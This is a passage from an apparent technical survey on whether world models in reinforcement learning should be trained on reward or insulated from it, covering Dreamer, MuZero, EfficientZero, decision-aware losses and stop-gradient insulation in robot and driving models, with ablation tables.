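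An insulated model retains information about reward only if that information also helps it predict observations. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) proposes a way to measure this overlap. The method finds the direction in the model's state to which the reward head is most sensitive, then computes how much of that direction lies in directions that would change some observation within a fixed number of steps. A value of 1 means that everything the reward head relies on affects observations within that period, while 0 means that none of it does, so a loss on those observations could not teach the model to track it. The measure depends on how the model scales its internal variables, so comparing values between models is risky.

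### What removing one signal can measure

An ablation on a single agent measures how much that agent relies on a signal under its existing settings. Researchers usually choose the network sizes, loss weights and learning rates with every signal on, then remove one signal without retuning. Dreamer-CDP's score might drop less if someone tuned the insulated version as carefully. However, the Atari results could understate how much reward helps in more detailed worlds. DreamerV2 took 64 × 64 greyscale images as input, and a model with 20 million parameters can capture most of what happens in an Atari game at that size. In a more detailed world, the model has to leave more out, so a reward signal that indicates what matters could help more.

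Each agent also had one fixed goal. A world model that has learned nothing specific to that goal might be easier to reuse, but a test on the original game doesn't measure this. The stop-gradient also doesn't remove all information about the goal. In the DreamerV2 and Dreamer-CDP tests, the world model still received gradients from predicting the end of an episode, which in many games means that the player has lost.

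Reward also influenced the data, because the actor that collected them was trained to score points. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes a design that removes this influence too. One policy explores using a bonus the agent generates itself. The task's reward trains only a detached reward predictor and a second policy, so it changes neither the world model nor how the agent explores. This separation holds when the researchers test the agent before it has practiced for a particular task. When they let it adapt to the task, both the reward and the new data update the world model.

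Most importantly, the Dreamer ablations cannot show how much performance is lost by excluding the return-maximising gradient from the world model, because every version excluded it. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, a 2026 study, comes closer to measuring this loss. Its agent schedules maintenance for a simulated jet engine. As the engine slowly wears out, dust and deposits build up on its parts and hide the wear. Cleaning removes this fouling. The simulator records the engine's true state, so the researchers could check what each encoder had learned about it.

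One encoder learned end to end with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher real returns than expected. It tracked the fouling, which the policy has to react to, and discarded the underlying wear. A second encoder learned only to predict its own codes of the sensor readings. It recovered the wear better and ignored the fouling. With this second encoder frozen and a policy trained on top with PPO, the agent matched the end-to-end agent on the simulator's default reward. It also kept the better estimate of wear, in an encoder that could serve other tasks.

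The insulation here is stricter than in the Dreamer tests, and the coupling it was compared with is stronger, yet insulation did not lower performance on that reward. This is a little surprising, since the frozen encoder left out what the policy is supposed to react to. The result covers one simulator, and an encoder is only part of a world model. The agent did not use the encoder to predict future states, so errors that build up over many predicted steps could not affect the comparison.

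### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 (Hafner et al., 2025) also learns from video first, but at a much larger scale. The agent learns Minecraft entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself. The hardest goal is to obtain a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

In the first phase, a network with 400 million parameters learns to compress the video frames. A transformer with 1.6 billion parameters then learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. (A transformer processes its input as units called tokens, and a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on others.) This phase involves neither reward nor choosing actions. It also needs few recorded actions. On one measure of image quality, a model trained with the actions for only 100 of the hours gained 85% as much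 accuracy from them as a model trained with all the actions.

The second phase turns the model into an agent. Hafner and colleagues add agent tokens, which carry a description of the current task, and attach heads that predict the player's next actions and the rewards. The training loss is now

video prediction loss − Σ ln p(action) − Σ ln p(reward)

where the sums run over the current step and the next eight. These gradients flow into the whole transformer. Dreamer 4's world model is therefore coupled in this phase, to both imitation and reward prediction, even though the agent is sometimes described as learning inside a separately trained model.

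An attention rule limits this coupling by letting the agent tokens read all the other tokens while preventing any other token from reading them. The predicted video therefore depends on the agent's actions and not directly on its task. Without the rule, the model could learn a misleading shortcut and predict how a recording ends from its task label, because the researchers label recordings with tasks that the player went on to accomplish. A recording labelled "diamond", for example, is one in which a diamond appears. The rule is nearly the reverse of a stop-gradient, because it keeps task information from directly entering the video prediction in the forward pass but still lets gradients from the agent tokens reach the weights that predict the video.

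In the third phase, the agent practises in imagination with the transformer frozen, and only the small policy and value heads learn. Hafner and colleagues note that training the whole transformer in this phase brings small additional benefits but takes more computation. They also have to keep applying the losses for video, reward and imitation, or the network would lose those abilities. This note is the most direct evidence from the Dreamer agents about how keeping the return-maximising gradient out of the transformer affects performance, and it suggests the effect is small. But the frozen transformer in this comparison had already been shaped by imitation and reward prediction.

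Over 1,000 test episodes, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds by learning from recordings alone. Hafner and colleagues also trained an agent on top of Gemma 3, a Google vision-language model that had learned from far more data, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Practice in imagination, the third phase, accounts for only part of Dreamer 4's lead. Before that phase, both agents had only imitated players, and the one built on the video model already did better. Predicting video therefore produced features useful for acting. The experiment did not include a version of Dreamer 4 whose second phase left the transformer unchanged, so it can't show how much reward prediction and imitation added to those features.

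*CausalDreamer* (2026) describes a similar design in which a stop-gradient keeps the imitation loss from changing the world model, although the world model still has its own reward head.

### Optimism from skewed data

A world model can become optimistic without any gradient from reward if its training data contain too many successes. Successes are rare in the Minecraft recordings, so in the second and third phases Hafner and colleagues drew half of the sequences at random and half from those where the player completed one of the tasks. They trained the policy to imitate only the successful half, and computed the video prediction loss only on the random half "to avoid optimistic generations".

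Suppose that players often try to jump across a pool of lava, and that 10% of them make it. A model trained on randomly chosen attempts learns to predict success 10% of the time. If half of the attempts it sees come instead from a collection of successes, the forecast that minimises its loss is

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55

An agent that practises in this model learns that jumping over lava is worth the risk. A stop-gradient would not help, because the model is accurate about the data it received.

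The bias arises because the data is selected by how each attempt ended. A dataset with few recordings of lava would make the model's predictions about lava less certain, but would not by itself make them too optimistic. Developers can therefore select training data by situation with less risk than by outcome. In Dreamer 4, the reward head learns from the mixture, so its forecasts of rewards a few steps ahead may still be somewhat too high.

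### Policies that exploit a fixed model

Even an insulated model trained on representative data makes errors, and a policy trained inside it tends to find the errors that make plans look better than they are. Suppose ten plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5, and the highest of 1,000 would average about 3.2. The more thoroughly the agent searches, the more it overestimates the plan it picks. The search selects errors the model already has, whereas training the model on imagined return would create new ones of this kind.

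An agent that can act in the real environment corrects many of these errors by carrying out the plan that looked best and storing the result. If the model wrongly predicted a gap in a wall, the next image shows solid wall, and the ordinary prediction loss removes the gap. If the reward head predicted points that never came, its own loss lowers the forecast, even when a stop-gradient separates it from the rest of the model. The policy therefore collects data where the model is too optimistic, and the model can be corrected without a reward gradient entering it. Errors that make a good plan look bad last longer, because the agent won't try that plan unless it deliberately explores.

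The correction can fail when informative experience is scarce. Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, studied DreamerV3 in AntMaze, a maze task where it received almost no reward. The agent imagined rewards 50 times higher than the real ones and could get high imagined returns while failing the task completely. DreamerV3 normally trains its world model to predict reward, so this kind of training does not guarantee that an agent won't exploit its model's errors.

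Dreamer 4 gets no new experience during training, so Hafner and colleagues restrict the policy instead. They penalise it for departing from a frozen copy of the policy that imitated human players. This keeps the agent near situations that appear in the recordings, where the model is more likely to be right. The policy update also uses only whether an imagined result was better or worse than expected, not by how much, so one absurdly large imagined reward cannot dominate it. However, a policy that has to stay close to human play cannot easily discover a much better strategy. Hafner and colleagues name small amounts of corrective data from real play as a promising next step.

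## Models trained to serve decisions compared with models trained to predict

The Dreamer agents train their world models mainly to predict observations, with reward as an extra target. Other agents train the model mainly on quantities that matter for choosing actions, such as reward and value. The argument for this is that a more accurate model doesn't always make a better agent.

### Objective mismatch

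Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how closely a model's accuracy correlates with the performance of a planner that uses it. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah. Each model learned to maximise the likelihood of the next state, given the current state and action. They then used each model to plan actions and compared the reward earned over ten trials with the model's likelihood.

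Models with a higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data covering the whole range of possible states. This makes sense because a planner that keeps the pole upright never visits most of those states, so errors there don't reduce its reward.

Lambert and colleagues deliberately searched for an accurate model that performs badly. They started from a cart-pole model that achieved a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its weights. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly, so a model with a good likelihood can still perform badly. Ordinary training doesn't search for such models, so the experiment doesn't measure how much reward developers usually lose.

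One partial remedy gave more weight to training examples close to an expert's trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but a developer has to know a good trajectory in advance. Training only on points very close to the trajectory made performance worse, because the planner sometimes strayed from it.

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, compared four world models on one navigation task. A simulated robot had to cross an arena with 12 obstacles, some of them moving, using distance readings from a laser scanner. All four learned from the same 200 episodes and were used by the same planner.

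| World model | Prediction error | Average reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model of the kind Dreamer uses | 0.72 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.90 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Physics formula with a learned correction | 1.18 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Single learned network | 1.47 | −2.15 | 14% |

Three of the four models performed equivalently, within a margin of about a quarter of the typical reward range, even though the least accurate of them had twice the prediction error of the most accurate. The fourth, an ensemble, performed significantly worse than the single network despite predicting better. The abstract of *Learning from World Feedback* nevertheless describes all four as equivalent.

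Wang then kept the world model and planner fixed and added a risk penalty to the planner's objective. The collision rate was 26% without a penalty and rose to 34% with one based on the model's uncertainty. It fell to 14% with a penalty from a small separate network trained on past collisions, and to 1% with one based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle. Information about what matters for the task can improve decisions without changing the world model. Wang limits the finding to environments that are partly hidden and have hard constraints such as walls. In smooth, fully visible tasks, better prediction is associated with better planning.

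Better prediction also helped in Kim (2026), *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*. Kim trained transformer world models of various sizes on recordings of an expert agent playing 26 Atari games. When one model learned all the games, increasing its size beyond a certain point improved its predictions for every game. Policies trained only inside well-scaled models closed a median of 77% of the gap between random play and the expert. Because the recordings came from an expert, the models were accurate in the situations that a good policy reaches. Lambert and colleagues also found a link between accuracy and reward in those situations.

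### How MuZero trains its model

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took the opposite approach with MuZero. Its model consists of three functions:

s₀ = h(observations so far)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

The representation function h turns what the agent has seen into a hidden state, s₀. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a value v and a policy p, which gives a probability for each next action.

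MuZero chooses each action with a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. Starting from s₀, the search applies g to follow a sequence of actions. It favours actions that have high estimated values, to which f assigns high probability, or that it has rarely tried. After 800 simulated sequences in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, the agent picks an action according to how often the search visited it. These visit counts usually give a better policy than the policy that f outputs.

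To train the model, MuZero replays part of a real game. It encodes the observations at one moment, feeds in the next five actions that the agent actually took, and minimises

Σₖ [ reward loss + value loss + policy loss ] + c‖θ‖²

where the last term keeps the weights θ small. The target for the reward is the reward the agent received. The target for the policy is the search's visit counts at that step. In board games, the target for the value is the final result. In Atari games, it is the sum of the next few real rewards plus the search's estimate of everything after them. These losses train h, g and f together. No loss compares the hidden state with the next image, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't help it predict reward, value or policy.

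The policy loss trains the agent to imitate the actions favored by its own search. All three losses train the model for accuracy, but the Atari value target can still introduce optimism because it uses the search's estimate, which comes from the same model. If the model overrates a situation, the error can become part of its own target until real rewards correct it.

In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind agent that had been given the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of the human level, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best previous agent, which had no world model. Neither result shows how much end-to-end training contributed, because no version of MuZero learned its model from prediction alone. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's losses with R2D2's and removed the search, the agent learned more slowly on Ms. Pacman and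 reached a much lower score. The experiment can't separate the effects of those two changes.

### Adding a prediction loss

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a version of MuZero that was also trained to reconstruct observations. Its model became slightly more accurate, but the agent's behaviour did not change in any important way.

A prediction loss matters much more when data are scarce. The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, about two hours of play. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that MuZero averaged only 56%. They argued that its targets contain too little information to train a model quickly, because the reward is one number per step and is often zero, and early value estimates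 are noisy.

Their agent, EfficientZero, adds a consistency loss. Suppose that the agent sees observation o, takes action a, and then sees o′. The loss makes the predicted hidden state similar to the encoding of what actually came next:

g(h(o), a) ≈ sg(h(o′))

The stop-gradient, sg, prevents training from moving the target to meet the prediction. The model still learns from reward, value and policy as well as from this prediction, so the stop-gradient does not insulate it from reward. A hidden state contains at least several hundred numbers, so predicting it gives the model much more information at each step than reward does.

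EfficientZero has two other additions. It predicts the total reward over the next few steps, which is easier than predicting exactly when each reward will arrive, and it corrects value targets that come from outdated policies. Ye and colleagues removed each of the three additions in turn.

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without the consistency loss | 88% | 34% |
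| Without total-reward prediction | 148% | 55% |
| Without corrected value targets | 147% | 84% |
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |

The consistency loss made the largest difference. Breakout alone contributes about 55 points to EfficientZero's mean, but the median also fell when the loss was removed, so the benefit was not confined to a few games. Ye and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn hidden states back into images. It could recover the basic picture from predicted states when the model was trained with the consistency loss, but only the current image when it wasn't.

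A model trained only to serve decisions can perform poorly because it has too little to learn from. The experiment does not show that prediction alone would be enough, because every version kept the reward, value and policy losses.

### Agents compared on Atari 100k

Later agents, most of them trained mainly to predict, also score well on Atari 100k. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports results for several, including its own agent of the same name.

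| Agent | Main training signals for the world model | Searches before acting | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value and policy | Yes | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero | Reward, value, policy and the next hidden state | Yes | 194% | 109% |
| DreamerV3 | Images and reward | No | 125% | 49% |
| DIAMOND | Images | No | 146% | 37% |
| DyMoDreamer | Images and reward | No | 157% | 71% |

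DIAMOND comes closest to an insulated agent. Its image model learns only to generate the next frame, and separate networks predict reward and choose actions. Its mean score is higher than DreamerV3's, but its median is lower. In the same comparison, a version of DreamerV3 that rebalances the image and reward losses had a mean score of 137%. The relative weight of the reward loss may therefore matter, as well as whether it is included.

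We can't tell from these numbers whether coupling helps, because the agents differ in too many other ways. EfficientZero, for example, searches through possible futures before every action. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero's successor, *EfficientZero V2* (2024), as the leader on the benchmark, but excludes agents that search from its own comparison for fairness. It also reports a mean of 112% for DreamerV3, not 125%. That 13-point difference is larger than the gap between DIAMOND and DyMoDreamer.

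Replay and computation also affect scores. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, tested BBF, an agent that learns action values directly and has an extra loss for predicting its own future hidden states. BBF works best with eight training updates per game step, but they had enough computation for only two. They reported the average of the middle half of all scores, which limits the influence of extreme games, on a scale where 1 is the human level. BBF scored 0.84. Averaging the value estimates of five BBF networks raised this to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computation. A single network of similar total size scored only 0.72 and took 14 times as much. The three agents' scores differed considerably even though all had the same kinds of training signal.

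Adding a prediction loss to an agent that learns action values does not always close the gap with a full world model. One such agent, described in *NASDAQ* (2026), had a mean of 93%, compared with 125% for DreamerV3.

### Making the important errors count

Decision-aware methods try to keep the benefits of prediction while making the model most accurate where errors would affect decisions. Value-aware model learning, introduced in 2017, compares the values of the predicted and real next states instead of the states themselves:

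loss = ( E_model[V(s′)] − E_real[V(s′)] )²

As with value equivalence, the model is not penalized for predicting the wrong state if that state has the same value as the true one. However, the model now depends on V, which is mostly a guess early in training.

Value-gradient weighting, or VaGraM, keeps the ordinary comparison between states but adjusts the importance of each part:

loss = Σᵢ (∂V/∂sᵢ)² (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)²

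Here sᵢ is one feature of the real next state and ŝᵢ is its prediction. If moving a ball by one unit changes the value by 10, and moving a cloud by one unit changes it by 0.1, an error in the ball's position adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as an equal error in the cloud's. The loss is still lowest when the prediction is correct, so the weighting makes training prioritize the features that most affect the value without making the predictions optimistic.

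Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, extended this idea to images. They weighted each pixel by how strongly it affected DreamerV3's policy, then used a pretrained model to divide the image into objects and averaged the weights within each object. They also gave every pixel a small uniform weight, which kept the agent from completely ignoring things its policy had not yet learned to use. Finally, they trained the image encoder to discard information about the agent's previous action, which the world model already receives directly.

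The policy influences the world model by setting the weights in the world model's prediction loss, although that loss measures only image reconstruction errors. A stop-gradient on the policy's output would not block this influence.

The test used simulated robots in front of a background of coloured squares. The squares changed in a complicated way, but the agent's previous action and the time completely determined the pattern. DreamerV3 learned to reproduce the background very well but often lost track of the robot. The table gives scores for a running robot, averaged over three training runs.

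| Agent | Plain background | Distracting background |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 158 |
| Full policy-shaped prediction | 712 | 383 |
| Only the removal of action information | 674 | 324 |
| Only value-gradient weights | 382 | 446 |
| DrQv2, which has no world model | 736 | 565 |

Policy-shaped prediction, which uses the policy to weight the loss, more than doubled DreamerV3's score against distractors. Removing the duplicate action information achieved about three quarters of that gain without the weighting, and a developer could make that change to an insulated model. Value-gradient weights alone did even better against the distractors but made the agent worse on a plain background. DrQv2, which learns its image features from reward, coped best with the distractors. On a harder task, making a one-legged robot stand with distractors present, only one of three runs with policy-shaped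 prediction learned a successful policy.

The joint bound in *Mismatched No More* goes further, because it lets return itself shape the model. As the opening section described, Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and policy on one objective, which rewards high returns and penalises unrealistic transitions. The penalty needs the real transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know, so they train a classifier to distinguish real transitions from generated ones. If the classifier gives a transition a probability C of being real, the agent uses

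log r + log( C / (1 − C) )

as its reward. The second term is negative when a transition looks generated. The bound on real return holds only if the classifier is perfect.

On larger control tasks, the classifier term hurt performance by discouraging exploration, so Eysenbach and colleagues removed it from the policy's reward and kept it only in the model's training. With this change, the bound no longer applies. The resulting agent performed about as well as MBPO, a standard agent with a prediction-trained model, on three movement tasks and better on four tasks with a robotic hand. But the researchers suggest that the improvement on the hand tasks may come from a more accurate model, produced by the agent's way of generating transitions, rather than from coupling. They also tried value-aware learning and a value-weighted loss on one of the hand tasks, and both performed poorly.

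Some of the model's predictions were wrong in ways that may make a task easier to learn. When the task was to push a puck, it predicted that the puck would move towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it. It also predicted that the half-cheetah was more likely to stay upright after tripping than it would be in the real simulator.

### Models biased on purpose

Some methods bias the model in the other direction. In offline learning, an agent has only fixed recordings, like Dreamer 4, so no new experience corrects a forecast that is too high. In 2022 Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes proposed RAMBO, which trains the model to make the current policy do badly while still fitting the recordings. The policy maximises imagined return, and the model minimises

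−log-likelihood of the recordings + λ · imagined return

where λ is a small weight. In situations that the recordings cover well, the likelihood keeps the model close to the truth. Elsewhere it has little effect, so the model predicts bad outcomes and the policy learns to stay in familiar territory.

Penalizing a world model for imagined return can lower the agent's actual return, as in the forecasting example from the opening section. An event has a true probability of 0.36, and acting earns 15p − 5 on average, where p is the event's probability, so the average return is 0.4. Subtracting 0.02 times the imagined return from the log-likelihood lowers the forecast to about 0.30. At that forecast, acting has a negative expected return, so the agent declines a bet that is profitable on average. Developers can instead restrict the policy and leave the model accurate, as with Dreamer 4.

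Adding optimism addresses a different problem. Suppose an agent has two slot machines. Machine A pays out 50% of the time and machine B 70%, but a few unlucky tries make B look worse than A. An agent that always acts on its most likely model will keep playing A and never discover its mistake.

Reward-biased maximum likelihood, which Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982, fixes this by favouring models that promise a higher return. Let J(θ) be the best return possible if model θ is true. An agent stuck with a wrong model θ̂ keeps following the policy that is best under θ̂. It has plenty of data about that policy, so it predicts the policy's return correctly, and therefore

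J(θ̂) = real return of the agent's policy ≤ J(true model)

A wrong model that the agent gets stuck with can never predict a higher return than the true model. If the agent adds a small bonus for J(θ) to the likelihood, it will eventually prefer a model that leads it to try the better machine. This is the theory behind *Optimistic World Models*, described in the opening section. The argument assumes that the agent can test its optimistic forecasts, which an offline agent can't do.

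### Unfamiliar policies, levels and tasks

A model trained to serve one policy may be less useful for judging another. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero agents on cart-pole, a lunar-landing game and Breakout, then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence would really bring. The predictions were accurate over one or two steps but worse over longer sequences and for actions the agent was unlikely to take. In cart-pole and the landing game, models saved early in training made large errors when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agent learned later.

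MuZero's model is less accurate for actions that its policy considers unlikely, which limits how much the agent can improve by planning. Its search normally favours likely actions, and so stays where the model is fairly accurate. He and colleagues removed that guidance and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. Search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, but worked to some extent in cart-pole, where it did much better when given the real rules instead of the learned model. They tested only plain MuZero, but suspect that a model with an extra prediction loss would generalise better from limited data.

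Training on observations does not guarantee a reusable model either. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the final world models of five agents and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, DIAMOND's original policy scored 19.7 and its new one scored −9.6. Simulus fell from 20.8 to −11.6, and STORM from 18.7 to −21. They trained only one copy of each original agent, but tests of four of the agents on 26 games gave similar results. STORM's new policies did worse than the originals in every game, and those of the other three did worse in at least 22.

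The generated games showed obvious errors, such as balls that vanished or reversed direction. An agent that keeps playing can correct these errors as it encounters them, so its model only has to be accurate in or near the situations its current policy reaches. When Lu and colleagues stopped updating the models partway through training, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as expected, but Simulus did not.

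They also added an extra loss for reconstructing the ball and trained new models on fixed recordings. Scores improved from −9.6 to −1.0 for policies trained inside DIAMOND's model and from −16.8 to −5.1 for those trained inside Simulus's model, but did not improve for those trained inside STORM's. A person chose the ball as the important object, so the extra loss directed the model toward it without using reward. This is harder to do when what matters is a rule or physical mechanism with no specific location in the image.

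Anand, Walker and colleagues tested generalisation more directly in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021). They added self-supervised losses, which use the observations themselves as targets, to MuZero. These losses helped the agent play unseen levels of Procgen, a collection of games that can generate endless new levels with the same rules and goal but different layouts. The losses did not consistently help on Meta-World, where a robot arm has to perform new tasks that can require behaviour the agent has never practised.

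The most extreme form of coupling uses no prediction loss. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) let an agent see its environment only some of the time. The rest of the time, the agent received the output of an internal model, which took the agent's last observation and action as input. They trained the model and policy together to maximise real reward. The model never had to match the missing observations, but if its output was misleading, the agent would do badly.

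The agents developed useful world models. One that saw only 10% of the steps learned to swing up a pole and balance it, and another could still drive in a car-racing game when it missed 70% of the frames. The models had gaps wherever accuracy did not affect the reward. The cart-pole model predicted that the pole would balance at a slight angle, which was good enough because occasional real observations corrected the error. In a grid world, one typical model learned what happens when the agent moves down or right, but not up or left. The car-racing model tended to ignore the car's forward motion unless a turn was visible.

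Freeman and colleagues also trained new policies entirely inside the cart-pole models and tested them in the real environment. Some of the reward-trained models produced better policies than a prediction-trained model of the same size. This advantage disappeared when they made the prediction-trained model ten times wider, as one would expect from the theory of misspecified models.

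## Robot and driving experiments that block the action gradient

Developers of robots and self-driving cars have tested stop-gradients in models much larger than most of the game agents, sometimes by training the same model with and without one. The blocked gradient usually comes from errors in copying demonstrated actions, not from reward. The experiments measure how much performance an agent loses when the part that chooses actions can't change the part that interprets the scene, so they are evidence about insulating a world model from reward only by analogy. In the most common designs, the interpreting part also isn't a full world model, because it was trained to describe images and answer questions about them, not to predict what happens next.

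### The backbone and the action expert

A vision-language-action model starts from a backbone, a large vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web. Developers add an action expert, a smaller network that turns the backbone's features into movements. In π0, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, the backbone's language model has about 2 billion parameters and the action expert has 300 million.

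The backbone could generate movements itself, as tokens, the way it generates words, but this is slow. π0-FAST, a version of π0 that works this way, takes about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found that π0-FAST took twice as long as their own model to clear a table.

An action expert is faster, and usually learns by flow matching. Training takes a short sequence of demonstrated movements, a, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

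a_t = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

where t lies between 0 and 1. The expert receives a_t and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration, by minimising squared error. To act, it starts from pure noise and follows its own predicted directions in about ten small steps. If some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, this procedure can generate either movement, where a single best guess would steer into the middle.

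The backbone and the expert interact only through attention. At each layer, every token in the backbone has a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds content. The expert compares its own queries with the keys to determine how much of each value to use. Driess and colleagues apply a stop-gradient, sg, to the backbone's keys and values:

weights = softmax( Q_a · [sg(K_b), K_a]ᵀ )

output = weights · [sg(V_b), V_a]

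Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, b marks the backbone and a marks the action expert. Because the backbone takes no input from the expert, the expert's errors could change the backbone's weights only through the backbone's keys and values, and the stop-gradient prevents this.

### Knowledge insulation

Driess and colleagues designed their method, knowledge insulation, to protect what the backbone had learned from the web, rather than to prevent biased beliefs. They argue that because a new action expert starts with random weights, its gradients damage that knowledge, and the robot then follows instructions less reliably. In one example, π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of trash instead.

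The method also keeps training the backbone on general image-and-text data and trains it to predict the demonstrated movements as discrete tokens. The tokens come from FAST, which compresses a sequence of movements before converting it to tokens. The robot does not use these tokens when it acts. The expert cannot read them during training, because it could otherwise copy the demonstrated movements from them.

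The tokens are essential to the method. Driess and colleagues write that the stop-gradient is sensible "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions directly. The backbone therefore receives no gradient from the action expert but is still trained to imitate actions.

In tests on real robots that cleared tables, folded shirts and put household items in drawers, the method performed best. Each model attempted each task ten times. Models that let the expert's gradient into the backbone were worse at following instructions when putting items in a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen. On clearing a table, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance.

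That last figure reflects more than the stop-gradient, because π0 also lacked action tokens and general image-and-text data. A fairer comparison is with a model that differs only in letting the gradient through. That model performed well at clearing tables when trained on data from one type of robot, but completed less of the task when trained on data from many types. Models without the stop-gradient could also follow instructions well if their training included image-and-text data, so the stop-gradient and the extra data have partly overlapping effects.

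Models with a frozen backbone did badly at both the drawer task and shirt folding, with scores as low as 0%, even though freezing completely protects the backbone's knowledge. Driess and colleagues conclude that features learned from web images and text are not enough to control a robot. Much of the benefit they attribute to insulation therefore depends on the backbone learning about actions in another way.

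### Separating the tokens from the gradient

*Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA study, compares four versions of a driving model, trained with and without action tokens and with and without the stop-gradient. One version had the stop-gradient but no action tokens, a combination Driess and colleagues did not test. All four versions kept learning from image-and-text data.

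The driving model reads images from several cameras and writes a short rationale for what it is about to do. An action expert then generates the next 6.4 seconds of acceleration and steering. In the versions with tokens, the backbone also learns to predict the same 6.4 seconds as 128 discrete tokens. Removing the tokens did not increase the weight of the remaining text targets, so a change in text weighting does not confound the comparison. Even without tokens, the backbone still received some information about actions, because some of its training rationales describe the intended driving response.

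Hancock and colleagues first compared the models' planned routes with recorded human driving. The stop-gradient made little difference with tokens, but without them, letting the gradient through reduced the average position error by 26% on ordinary scenes and 24% on unusual ones.

They then let each model drive in a simulator, where its own mistakes affect what it sees next. They ran 827 scenes five times each and measured route progress. They also repeated the experiment with three training schedules of 300,000 steps each. In the first, the backbone and expert trained together from the start. In each of the other two, only one of these components trained for the first 100,000 steps.

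| Training schedule | Insulated, tokens | Coupled, tokens | Insulated, no tokens | Coupled, no tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together from the start | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.425 | 0.601 |
| Backbone first | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| Expert first | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.604 |

When both parts trained together, coupling raised route progress by 17% with tokens and by 41% without them. Tokens therefore replaced only part of what the gradient provided. Coupling made no difference when the backbone trained first and had tokens.

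Even without tokens, training the backbone first raised the insulated model's progress from 0.425 to 0.555, although its first 100,000 steps used only image-and-text data and its expert received about a third fewer updates. This is possibly because the expert learned from features that had already stabilized. Some of the apparent performance loss from insulation may therefore come from training the backbone and expert at the same time.

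A developer would choose the best schedule for each design. On that basis, the best insulated model scored about 8% below the best coupled model, both with tokens (0.648 versus 0.703) and without them (0.555 versus 0.604). That gap is much smaller than the 41% figure, although the best insulated model without tokens was still 21% below the best model overall.

### Safety and robot manipulation

The coupled model sometimes drove less safely than the insulated one even when it made similar or greater progress along the route. In the backbone-first schedule with tokens, the two models made almost equal progress and drove about 129 metres per run. The coupled model caused a collision in 11.7% of runs, compared with 7.6% for the insulated one, and left the road more often. With the expert trained first, coupling increased at-fault collisions from 6.1% to 9.7%, while distance rose by only 4%.

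When both parts trained together with tokens, at-fault collision rates were nearly equal, at 9.0% with coupling and 8.7% without. Coupling reduced total collisions, including those that were not the model's fault, from 22.5% to 16.4%, but the car was in the wrong lane more often. Without tokens, coupling reduced at-fault collisions under every schedule. A developer who cares more about avoiding crashes than about progress could therefore reasonably prefer insulation with tokens.

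Hancock and colleagues repeated the experiment on simulated robot arms with two other models, MolmoAct2 and their own version of π0.5, the successor to π0. They trained each model's backbone and expert together. The tasks were stacking blocks, putting food in a bowl and placing a sponge on a pan. The scores below are the average share of each task's steps that the robot completed.

| Version | π0.5 version | MolmoAct2 |
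|---|---|---|
| Insulated, tokens | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Coupled, tokens | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Insulated, no tokens | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Coupled, no tokens | 32.9% | 36.5% |

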